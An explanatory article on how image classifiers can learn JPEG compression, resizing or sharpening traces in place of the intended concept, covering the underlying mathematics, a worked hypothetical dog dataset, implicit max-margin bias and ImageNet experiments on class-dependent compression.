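# When an Image Classifier Learns a Preprocessing Artifact Instead of the Concept

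## How classifiers learn and how processing marks an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "cat", to a picture. To build one, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. The labels are meant to capture an intended concept, such as dogs. But cameras, websites and software also leave marks in a photograph's pixels, called processing traces or preprocessing artifacts. If the dog photographs were processed differently from the others, a rule that detects these traces may reproduce the labels just as well as a rule that recognizes dogs.

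### From pixels to labels

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue, and each usually runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier ordinarily receives only these numbers, without the file's name, its format, or the header in which a camera records its model and settings.

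A classifier is a function from that grid to a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is its answer. Each possible image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The network divides that space into regions, one where the answer is "dog", another where it is "cat", and the surface where the answer changes is the decision boundary. Changing an image's pixels moves its point, and if the point crosses the boundary, the label changes.

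Training determines where the boundary lies by adjusting the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For a single image, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training starts with random weights and a small batch of labelled images. It calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times.

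The loss depends on the probabilities and the labels, and no part of it refers to dogs. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Invisible Shortcuts* that because training only minimizes error, a model will exploit a predictive cue whether or not it relates to the intended task.

A network with millions of weights might also just memorise its training images. To check for this, engineers set aside some of the labelled pictures, called held-out data, and measure the network's accuracy on them after training. A good score means that the rule the network learned also works on new pictures from the same source. The score doesn't show which rule that is, because held-out pictures usually went through the same processing as the training pictures, and a rule that relies on traces of that processing will also score well.

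### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Pixel values along a row of clear sky might run 180, 180, 181, 181, 182, which is a low frequency. On a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, the values jump up or down at every pixel, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. In a photograph, the outline of an animal is mostly low-frequency content, while fur, grass and camera noise add high-frequency patterns, which change over a few pixels.

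People see fine patterns poorly, especially when the contrast is low. A one-pixel checkerboard that alternates between 121 and 135 is hard to tell from plain grey at a normal viewing distance, but the difference is obvious in the pixel values.

### What JPEG does to a picture

JPEG, the most common format for photographs since the 1990s, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The encoder, the program that writes the file, first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The eye sees less fine detail in colour than in brightness, so the encoder usually applies chroma subsampling, which stores the colour values at a lower resolution, often one pair for each square of two by two pixels.

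Next the encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and treats each block on its own. It subtracts 128 from every value, so that the numbers centre on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the 64 pixel values as the strengths of 64 fixed wave patterns:

F(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the shifted pixel value in column x and row y, both numbered from 0 to 7. The pattern has u half-waves across the block and v down it, and C equals 1/√2 when its argument is zero and 1 otherwise. F(0,0) represents the block's average brightness and F(7,7) its finest pattern. In principle this step loses no information, because the inverse formula recovers the pixels.

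Rounding causes the loss of detail. The encoder divides each of the 64 strengths by a separate step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder later multiplies by the same step. The standard's example table has a step of 16 for the average and 99 for the finest pattern, so fine detail is rounded much more coarsely. In one block from a real photograph, the strength for the average was 235.6. Dividing by 16 and rounding gives 15, which the decoder turns into 240. Of the block's 64 numbers, 58 round to zero. The top row of pixels went in as 139, 144, 149, 153, 155, 155, 155, 155 and came out as 144, 146, 149, 152, 154, 156, 156, 156, and no pixel in the block changed by more than five levels.

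The faint checkerboard from above has a strength of about 46 in the finest pattern, and 46 divided by 99 rounds to zero. Its other strengths also round to zero, so the block comes back as flat grey. With steps half as large, 46 divided by 50 rounds to one and the checkerboard survives, but its contrast is no longer even. The original stood 7 levels above and below grey everywhere. Because the finest wave pattern is strong in the middle of a block and weak at its borders, the checkerboard now stands about 12 levels from grey at the centre of each block and less than one at the corners. Compression has added a variation in contrast that repeats every eight pixels.

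The quality setting controls the size of the steps. In the Independent JPEG Group's software, whose manual is available as Debian's *usage.txt*, the setting runs from 0 to 100 and scales the whole table. A value of 50 leaves the example table unchanged, and the default of 75 roughly halves the steps. The group recommends values between 50 and 95. Even at 100, where every step is 1, colour subsampling and rounding errors remove some information, and repeatedly opening and saving a picture adds to the damage. The standard itself, ISO/IEC (1993), has no default table and lets applications supply their own, so two programs can compress the same photograph differently even when both are set to 75.

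JPEG compression leaves three kinds of trace in the pixels: slight breaks along the 8-by-8 grid, a loss of fine detail, and wave strengths that cluster at multiples of the step sizes. Saving the decoded image in a lossless format such as PNG does not remove them. People who examine photographs for forgery have long used these traces. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) describes methods that determine whether an image was ever a JPEG and estimate some of the compression settings. It adds that a later, stronger compression tends to destroy the traces of an earlier one, so often only the most recent part of an image's history can be recovered.

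### Resizing and sharpening

Resizing software uses interpolation to compute pixels that the camera never recorded, taking weighted averages of neighbouring values. If a program doubles the row 10, 20, 40, 30 in the simplest way, the result is 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30, in which every second value is exactly the mean of the two beside it. An untouched photograph has no such regularity. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, described how scaling and rotating an image introduce statistical correlations of this general kind and how a program can detect them automatically. The pattern depends on the resizing factor and the interpolation formula. *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) reports that linear and cubic interpolation are both very popular, and that JPEG's block pattern, which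 is also periodic, can confuse a detector built for resizing.

The usual method of sharpening a picture's edges, unsharp masking, makes a blurred copy, subtracts it from the original, and adds some of the difference back. If a row of pixels crossing an edge has the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the middle two values to 100 and 150. Adding back half the difference gives 50, 50, 25, 225, 200, 200, so the dark side dips just before the edge and the bright side overshoots just after it. A strong overshoot is visible as a halo. Ding, Zhu and colleagues, in *Edge perpendicular binary coding for USM sharpening detection*, use the overshoot to recognise sharpened images. Imatest, a company that sells camera-testing software, says that almost every digital camera sharpens its JPEG output, some models far more than others, so a picture may carry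 this trace before anyone has edited it.

### Why a network can pick up what people overlook

JPEG's designers aimed to preserve accuracy where people would notice errors and reduce it where they would not. A network computes with pixel values, so it can use a regular pattern of two-level changes in the same way as the outline of a head. Compression also leaves its trace throughout the image. A deviation too small to mean anything at one pixel becomes reliable evidence when it recurs over thousands of them, and networks routinely add up evidence across a whole image.

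Detecting this trace takes only simple arithmetic. The first layers of many image networks consist of small filters that slide over the picture, each computing a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels. A filter that subtracts the average of the left and right neighbours from the pixel between them gives zero at every interpolated value in the doubled row above, and usually a nonzero value at the original ones. Its output alternates, and a later layer can measure the alternation. Forensic analysts have designed similar detectors by hand; Stamm's *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (2012) describes the field's techniques as detecting imperceptible traces of editing. Training may produce such filters in a classifier without anyone designing them, provided that they help to lower the loss, which they do only if the trace is informative about the label.

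### How one class comes to be processed differently

This can happen without any carelessness that a reviewer would spot. Datasets often draw their classes from different places. Someone who wants pictures of birds and of kitchens may find the birds on a hobbyists' photo-sharing site and the kitchens in estate agents' listings, and each site processes uploads in its own way. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018) reports that social networks commonly delete most of the metadata, decode the picture, and compress it again under their own settings. Some also resize pictures, but only above a limit, which for Twitter at the time was 3 megabytes or 4096 by 4096 pixels. Platforms process images differently enough that *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) proposes using the JPEG information in a photograph's file to identify which platform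 handled it.

Software can also create differences between classes within a single project. If one team crops and saves the pictures for one class while a second team prepares the other class with another program, the two classes will have different rounding tables and perhaps different sharpening.

Most classifiers require a fixed input size, so the marks that resizing leaves depend on the size of the original. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 224 merges about 18 original pixels in each direction into each new one. The 8-pixel blocks of a JPEG grid then span less than half a pixel, and the grid almost disappears. Shrinking a 300-pixel picture to 224 leaves the blocks about six pixels wide, and enlarging a 150-pixel thumbnail adds an interpolation pattern. If one class consists mainly of thumbnails and the other of large photographs, the same code will mark the two classes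 differently.

People who download the finished dataset may have no record of this processing. In *Subtle Data Crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2021) found that many public databases of medical scans contain images that had already gone through hidden processing, including JPEG compression. They studied the reconstruction of scans, where such processing makes algorithms look better than they are, but processing goes unnoticed in the same way in datasets used for classification. Stojnić and colleagues argue that people tend to take and process everyday photographs of certain subjects under similar conditions. They measured a weak association between compression settings and labels in ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs.

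### Correlations, shortcuts and biases

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. For example, images labeled "bird" may be more heavily compressed than the other images in a dataset, though compression has nothing to do with being a bird. A model trained on such data may or may not rely on the correlated feature. If it does, the feature is called a shortcut. Finding that two classes differ in their compression therefore does not establish that a classifier uses the difference.

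A shortcut does no visible harm while the correlation lasts. The correlation can break under a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. For example, a website may change its compression settings, or users may send pictures straight from their phones. The birds look the same, but the trace is no longer correlated with them, so a classifier that relied on it starts to make mistakes.

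When a trace and a concept both predict the training labels, as in a set of dog photographs that all share one compression setting, inductive bias influences which one the classifier learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the network's design, its random starting weights, or the way the training procedure adjusts them. Stojnić and colleagues hold that pixel-level signals are simpler than high-level concepts and that optimisation favours simple signals, which would make the classifier more likely to learn the trace. But how simple a feature is depends on the network as well as the picture. A network with filters three pixels wide can detect an interpolation pattern in its early layers, but it needs many layers to detect a muzzle and two ears. A network that blurred every picture first would have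 much less of the trace to work with.

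## A dog dataset in which two rules fit the labels

Suppose a team wants a classifier that separates photographs of dogs from all other photographs. The team collects 5,000 dog pictures from one source and 5,000 pictures of cats, cars, kitchens and beaches from another. A resizing program has processed every dog picture but none of the others, leaving a faint high-frequency trace in which brightness alternates by two levels from pixel to pixel. Nobody on the team can see the trace, and no file records it.

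The dataset is hypothetical, and the example has no known published source. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong forum essay about images made to fool classifiers, makes the similar point that a high-frequency pattern people don't notice is "fair game" for telling classes apart, as far as accuracy on familiar data is concerned. In an invented dataset, the trace can appear in every dog image, which makes it possible to work out exactly how far the labels narrow down the rule.

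### Two full cells and two empty ones

Sorting the pictures by what they show and by whether they carry the trace gives four cells.

| | Trace present | Trace absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5,000 | 0 |
| Not a dog | 0 | 5,000 |

The dog rule labels a picture "dog" if it shows a dog, and the trace rule labels it "dog" if it carries the trace. Both rules are right on all 10,000 pictures. They give different labels only for conflict images, which are dogs without the trace and other pictures with it. The team has no conflict images, so those cells are empty.

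Even if the classifier responds only to dogs and traces, four rules fit the labels, including these two, because it can give either answer in each of the two empty cells without affecting its training loss.

| Answer "dog" when the picture has | Dog without the trace | Other picture with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | dog | not a dog |
| the trace | not a dog | dog |
| both | not a dog | not a dog |
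| either | dog | dog |

A neural network can also learn a rule between these two, such as labeling an untraced dog image "dog" only when the animal is large and well lit. The dog rule and the trace rule are enough for the argument that follows.

### Equal likelihoods

Bayes' rule gives the effect that evidence should have on the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(labels | trace rule) / P(labels | dog rule)

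The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In his lecture slides on why neural networks find solutions that work, Louis, a physicist at Oxford, uses a likelihood for data without labelling errors that is 1 if a function labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The dog rule and the trace rule both get 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who initially thought the trace rule was three times as probable as the dog rule should still think so after 10,000 pictures.

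Random labelling errors don't help to tell the two rules apart. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong at random. Under each rule, a label that matches the rule's answer has a probability of 0.99, and one that doesn't has a probability of 0.01. The two rules give the same answer on every picture in the collection, so each label is equally probable under both, and no picture changes the odds between them. Even a million more pictures from the same two sources, held-out data included, would leave the odds unchanged.

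A single conflict image has far more effect. If the team adds one dog image without the trace and labels it "dog", the dog rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the trace rule gives it 0.01. Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the trace rule become 33 to 1 in favor of the dog rule.

Without conflict images, the prior odds alone determine how likely a network is to learn each rule. It isn't obvious what those odds are for a neural network, which holds no explicit beliefs about rules. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about machine learning, a character describes training, "to a first approximation", as a Bayesian update on the observation that a network with random weights happens to fit the training data. On that account, the prior odds are the relative frequency with which random weights produce each rule. If they produce the trace rule three times as often as the other rule,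 a trained network is three times as likely to follow the trace rule. Networks that fit 10,000 labels are too rare to count by drawing weights at random, so this account defines the prior odds but doesn't give their value.

People start from very different odds when they look at the same pictures. Someone looking through the two piles would immediately think of dogs and never consider pixel alternation. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports a claim by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior", one that fails to capture what people believe. The labels in the dog dataset would not correct such a prior, because they are equally probable under both rules.

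### A linear version with numbers

With a much simpler learner, we can calculate which boundary training produces. Suppose two numbers describe each picture, the first measuring how strongly it shows the concept and the second how strongly it shows the trace. Every dog in the training set is at (c, a), and every other picture is at (−c, −a). The training set has no dogs without the trace, which would be at (c, −a).

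A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × concept + w₂ × trace

The classifier answers "dog" if the score is positive. Infinitely many pairs of weights classify the training pictures perfectly, since any pair that makes w₁c + w₂a positive will do so. With c = 1 and a = 2, the weights (1, 0) give the dog rule and (0, 0.5) give the trace rule.

One of these boundaries has a special geometric property, which is that it lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. This distance is the margin. The same boundary has a second description, more useful for calculation: among all weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the maximum-margin rule has the smallest value of w₁² + w₂². The shortest weights that satisfy w₁c + w₂a = 1 point in the direction of (c, a), which gives

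w₁ = c / (c² + a²) and w₂ = a / (c² + a²)

and the score of a dog without the trace is therefore

(c² − a²) / (c² + a²)

If the trace is stronger than the concept, this number is negative and the classifier outputs "not a dog". The table compares two trace strengths, both with c = 1.

| | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (concept, trace) | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Score of a dog with the trace | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
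| Score of a dog without the trace | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 |

The two columns describe the same animals with the same labels and differ only in the size of the trace. Blurring every picture slightly before training could shrink the trace from 2 to 0.5. This changes the classifier's answer for every dog picture without the trace, although training accuracy is 100% before and after.

With a = 2, the dog rule's boundary is 1 unit from the nearest training points, and the trace rule's boundary is 2 units from them. The maximum-margin rule, which weights both features in proportion to their strength, achieves a distance of √5, or about 2.24. A stronger feature pushes the two classes further apart, so maximizing the margin gives it more weight, regardless of what the feature means.

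### How gradient descent arrives at that rule

Nothing in ordinary training mentions margins. The usual procedure, called gradient descent, only lowers the loss, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that in the linear case this is enough to produce the maximum-margin rule. Their theorem states that after t steps the weights have the form

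w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows no faster than log(log t). The weights become ever larger, but their direction, which alone determines the classifier's answers, approaches that of ŵ.

The theorem requires that some linear rule classify every training example correctly. The loss must be smooth, must always decrease as the score on the correct side rises, and must shrink exponentially for large scores, as the logarithmic loss does. The step size must stay fixed and below a limit that depends on the data, but the starting weights can be anything. The score has no constant term. A constant can be added as one more weight, but the boundary then differs somewhat from the standard maximum-margin boundary.

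Margins matter because a picture's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises. Late in training, a picture with a score of 5 has an influence of about e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, while a picture with a score of 10 has an influence of about 0.00005. The pictures with the lowest scores, which are nearest the boundary, therefore cause nearly all the change in the weights, and that change moves the boundary away from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the result as one particular solution out of infinitely many with no training errors.

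In the dog example, each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every dog picture's point, (c, a), to the weights and subtracts a positive multiple of every other picture's point, (−c, −a). Subtracting (−c, −a) is the same as adding (c, a), so every picture moves the weights in the same direction. With c = 1 and a = 2, that direction is (1, 2). To favour the concept over the trace without changing any training score, the weights would have to move along (2, −1), and no step has a component in that direction.

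Weights that start at zero are therefore on the maximum-margin line from the first step. Weights that start elsewhere take longer to approach it, sometimes much longer. Suppose the training set is one dog and one other picture, and the starting weights are (3, −1). A dog with the trace then scores 1 and a dog without it scores 5, so the classifier gets both right at the start. At a step size of 0.1, the average loss falls to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps, and the untraced dog still has a positive score. Its score drops below zero only after about 11,000 steps, when the loss is near 0.00009. The classifier's answer for the untraced dog therefore depends on when training stops, even though training accuracy is perfect at both points.

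Soudry and colleagues show that this slowness is general. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. A real training run may end long before the weights get close to that direction. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, leads to a different kind of margin and in the dog example would put all the weight on whichever feature is stronger.

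The theorem concerns linear classifiers, and image networks aren't linear. *Position* (2026), a paper about the role of ideas in machine learning research, notes that Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks in 2020. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed the margins growing during training on small image datasets. But the strength of a trace in a deep network depends partly on the network's early layers, so the formula with c and a can't predict which rule the network will learn from 5,000 resized dog pictures. Networks can, however, rely on narrow bands of detail. *What do neural networks learn in image classification* (2023) describes a classifier that still recognised container ships and Siamese cats from pictures containing only certain spatial frequencies. When the researchers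 kept the same frequencies from pictures of other things, its answers shifted towards "container ship" and "Siamese cat".

### A hundred conflict images

Real collections rarely have completely empty cells. Some dog photographs are not resized by the program, and some kitchen photographs are. Suppose that 99% of the dog photographs and 1% of the other photographs contain the trace.

| | Trace present | Trace absent |
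|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4,950 | 50 |
| Not a dog | 50 | 4,950 |

The dataset now has 100 conflict images, and the label agrees with the dog rule on every one of them. These labels would favour the intended concept if the classifier could recognise dogs perfectly, but some dogs are small, dark or half hidden, and some wolves look like dogs. Suppose the best dog rule available to the classifier is wrong on 4% of the pictures. It then makes 400 errors in training, while the trace rule makes 100. On held-out data from the same source, the error rates are again about 4% and 1%, so by either measure the engineers should prefer the trace rule.

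A classifier can do better still by using both kinds of evidence. The trace occurs in 99% of dog pictures and 1% of the rest, so its presence multiplies the odds of "dog" by 0.99/0.01, which is 99. In logarithms this is an addition. If the trace and the visible evidence are independent of each other once the label is known, and half the pictures are dogs, the best possible predictor for this dataset is

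log-odds of "dog" = visible evidence ± ln 99

with a plus sign when the trace is present and a minus sign when it is absent. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6.

Without the trace, the best predictor classifies a photograph as "dog" only when the animal is unmistakable. In a fairly clear photograph of a dog, the visible evidence might favour "dog" by 20 to 1, or 3.0 in log-odds. The absence of the trace lowers the total to 3.0 − 4.6 = −1.6, a probability of about 17%, so the predictor classifies the photograph as "not a dog". For a very clear photograph, with visible evidence of 1,000 to 1, the total is 6.9 − 4.6 = 2.3, and the probability of "dog" is about 91%.

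The figure of 4.6 depends on the independence assumption. If the resizing program had run mainly on close-up portraits, the trace would partly repeat information already in the picture, and the best predictor would add a different amount.

This behaviour directly lowers the loss. For example, suppose the visible evidence is a yes-or-no signal that is wrong for 4% of dogs and 4% of other pictures, independently of the trace, and the classifier reports accurate probabilities.

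| Evidence the classifier uses | Errors | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signal only | 4% | 0.168 |
| Trace only | 1% | 0.056 |
| Both | 1% | 0.028 |

Adding the trace to the visible signal cuts the loss to a sixth. Training is meant to minimise the loss on this data, so a procedure that ended with the visible signal alone would have failed. The distribution shifts if users send in photographs straight from their phones, half of them of dogs and none with the trace. The classifier that uses only the visible signal is then still right 96% of the time, while the other two answer "not a dog" to everything and are right half the time.

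### Three situations that look alike from outside

The classifier may therefore label an untraced dog "not a dog" for at least three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Situation | Dog dataset | Best predictor for the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The data leave the boundary underdetermined | No conflict images | Either rule, equally good |
| The data favour the concept, but training produces a rule that relies on the trace | Some conflict images, dogs always recognisable | Uses the concept alone |
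| The loss itself rewards using the trace | Some conflict images, dogs sometimes hard to recognise | Uses both |

In the underdetermined case, the engineers need information that more of the same data can't provide. Where the loss rewards using the trace, a better training procedure would only make the classifier rely on it more accurately, so the engineers have to change the data or the objective. The most surprising case is the remaining one, in which every dog is recognisable. The visible evidence is then so strong for every picture that adding or subtracting 4.6 changes no answer. A learner could reach zero loss from the concept alone, and the 100 conflict images count against the trace rule, so one would expect it to learn the dog rule.

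### A preference for the shortcut when the concept would do

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this expectation can fail. They note that most earlier work on shortcuts dealt with data in which using the shortcut lowers the loss. They instead studied tasks where a stable feature completely determines the label. A feature is stable if its relation to the label doesn't change between datasets.

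Their main experiment uses artificial data with 300 numbers per example. One number, the stable feature, always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these examples with the ordinary logarithmic loss, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, which is worse than guessing. Its test accuracy was no better than chance even after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around a billionth, so the failure wasn't due to training getting stuck.

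Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, as it does in the two full cells of the dog table, and about 30% on examples that correspond to conflict images. Yet the classifier had labelled every conflict example correctly in training. Puli and colleagues found that it did this by using the noise, which was different in each example and so let it memorise the conflict examples one by one.

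The linear dog example shows why a maximum-margin learner would do this. Take c = 1 and a = 2 again, and add a single dog without the trace, at (1, −2). With only two weights, this one conflict image is enough to change the maximum-margin rule to (1, 0), the pure dog rule. Now suppose the same photograph also has a detail that no other picture shares, such as an odd patch of gravel, with a strength of 3. The classifier gets a third weight for it, and the maximum-margin weights become about 0.41 for the concept, 0.30 for the trace and 0.39 for the gravel. The conflict image is classified correctly, with a score of 0.41 − 0.59 + 1.18 = 1. The next untraced dog has no gravel, so it scores 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 and is classified as "not a dog". The maximum-margin learner arrives at this rule because keeping the strong trace and memorising the exception takes smaller weights than learning the dog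 rule. An earlier analysis by Ahuja and colleagues found that standard training learns only the stable feature, which Puli and colleagues attribute to that analysis leaving out noise of this kind.

They also proved more generally that the maximum-margin rule almost certainly depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when conflict examples are fewer than a tenth of the total, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features. The proof doesn't specify the constants in these conditions, and their own experiment, with about 100 conflict examples in 1,000, is at the edge of the first condition. The classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so the common explanation that shortcuts arise because large models have more weights than training examples doesn't apply here. Giving conflict examples a larger share in the loss wouldn't help in the long run, since training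 would still tend to the same maximum-margin rule. Puli and colleagues also cite later proofs that training with Adam, a popular method, is similarly biased toward large margins, although Soudry and colleagues had warned that Adam changes the bias.

A classifier that relies on the shortcut gives ordinary examples higher scores than conflict examples, whereas one that uses only the stable feature can give them all the same score. So the researchers designed losses that penalise scores for being too high. For the artificial task, they proved that a linear rule with equal scores on all training examples must use the stable feature alone, provided there are more examples than weights. A small neural network trained on this kind of data did worse than chance with the standard loss and reached 100% test accuracy with the new ones.

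They then tried four such losses on three established datasets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, which correlates with gender. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, which correlates with mentions of certain groups of people. The figures are accuracies in the worst cell of each dataset's table.

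| Dataset | Standard loss | New losses | Standard loss, shortcut unknown | New losses, shortcut unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

For the first two columns of results, but not the last two, the researchers chose the training settings using data that recorded the shortcut for each example. The improvement is consistent, but each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the two CelebA runs with the standard loss differed a good deal. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) moved the standard loss's result on CelebA by more than 20 points. People can also disagree about whether hair is blond or a comment is toxic, so the assumption that a stable feature fully determines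 the label is weaker here than in the artificial data. None of the three datasets involves a processing trace, so the experiments didn't test whether a network would keep relying on one despite the evidence of 100 conflict images, though they make it plausible.

Equal scores would not help with the original 10,000 pictures, because two cells are empty. With c = 1 and a = 2, the weights (1, 0) give every dog a score of 1 and every other picture −1, and the weights (0, 0.5) give the same scores. One correctly labeled picture of an untraced dog without gravel would rule out the second pair of weights.

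## ImageNet classes given their own compression or blur

The resized dog pictures were hypothetical, but anyone with a standard dataset can build a real equivalent. Several groups of researchers have compressed or blurred ImageNet pictures differently depending on their class, then trained networks on the result. Because they added the compression or blur themselves, they know which classes have it, and they can make as many conflict images as they like by leaving it out of the test pictures.

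### The association already present in ImageNet

The weak association that Stojnić and colleagues measured between JPEG settings and labels in ImageNet differs between the collection's two main versions. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. ImageNet-21k has nearly 22,000 classes and about 14 million pictures. The researchers treated each file's quality level and colour subsampling as one setting and calculated Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories:

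V = √( χ² / (n · (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of pictures, and k is the number of settings or classes, whichever is smaller. χ² is the sum, over every combination of setting and class, of the squared difference between the actual number of pictures and the number expected if setting and class were unrelated, divided by the expected number. V is 0 when settings and classes are unrelated, and 1 when a picture's class determines its setting, provided there are at least as many classes as settings. The dog dataset with two empty cells has a V of 1, and 100 conflict images lower it to 0.98.

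V is 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Chance may account for part of both figures, because V comes out above 0 in a finite collection even when the categories are unrelated. With the plain formula, chance alone would give about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. The association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k after correcting for chance.

Stojnić and colleagues then compared publicly available networks of four designs, each trained on one collection or the other. Those trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to processing traces. But they had also seen about ten times as many pictures, sorted into finer classes, and the training procedures differed slightly. To test whether the correlation caused the difference in sensitivity, the researchers had to vary it and keep everything else the same.

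### Looking for a trace inside a trained network

A network turns a picture into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the answer from them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues used these features to test 47 networks that others had trained, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025).

The researchers first tested whether the features contain the trace. They recompressed each ImageNet picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features alone. Random guessing would be right one time in six. With features from the best of the networks trained to match pictures to captions, a family that includes OpenAI's CLIP, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time. It also passed 80% at identifying the amount of sharpening or resizing. The classifier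 was generally least accurate with features from networks trained without labels or captions.

A trace can be present in the features without affecting any answers, so a second test measures its effect. Each test picture is labeled by a vote among the ten training pictures with the most similar features. In one version, training pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture, and all other training pictures have a different one. In the other version, training pictures of the wrong classes share the test picture's compression instead. The photographs are the same in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the compression. Stojnić and colleagues use this difference, in percentage points, to measure how much a trace interferes with a network's recognition of the intended concept.

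Ramos and colleagues found that JPEG compression disrupted the networks' predictions most, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation formula mostly made no difference. When they gave all the training pictures one setting and all the test pictures another, as ordinary robustness tests do, accuracy typically fell only slightly. Such a change affects right and wrong classes alike, so a network can pass an ordinary compression test and still be vulnerable when compression differs between classes.

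Camera type had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. A network could find the match almost every time when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the search photograph, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. The researchers could not determine the cause of this sensitivity, because retraining such networks is expensive and many of the training datasets are private.

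### Twenty-two settings for a thousand classes

Stojnić and colleagues tested the most likely cause by changing the strength of the correlation in ImageNet-1k. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels from 75 to 95 with two ways of storing colour to get 22 mild compression settings, and randomly assigned one to each class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They did this for seven values of p from 0 to 100%, which made V roughly equal to p, and trained a new ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, on each version.

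When p was 0, compression carried no information about the class. A linear classifier could then identify the JPEG setting from the network's features only slightly better than chance, and less accurately than from those of a network trained on the original images. This suggests that even the weak natural correlation between compression and class in ImageNet affects the features a network learns. But recompression also gives the network a more even mix of JPEG settings than the original files do, which may explain part of the difference.

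As p rose, the JPEG setting could be inferred more accurately from the network's features, and compression interfered more with its classifications. Accuracy on the original test pictures hardly changed while the correlation was weak, then fell as it became strong. The researchers also made matching test sets by recompressing the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, and accuracy on these sets rose with p. The original and recompressed pictures show the same objects, so the growing gap in accuracy is due to compression. An engineer who had only the matching test pictures would conclude that the strongest correlation had produced the best classifier.

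At 100%, each class has a single setting, so V is 1, as in the dog dataset. But about 45 classes share each setting, so a rule based on the setting alone could be right for at most 22 of the 1,000 classes, or about 2% of the pictures. Picking out one class in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the setting provides at most 4.5. The other 5.5 must come from what the picture shows, so this experiment could not have produced an accurate network that ignored the objects.

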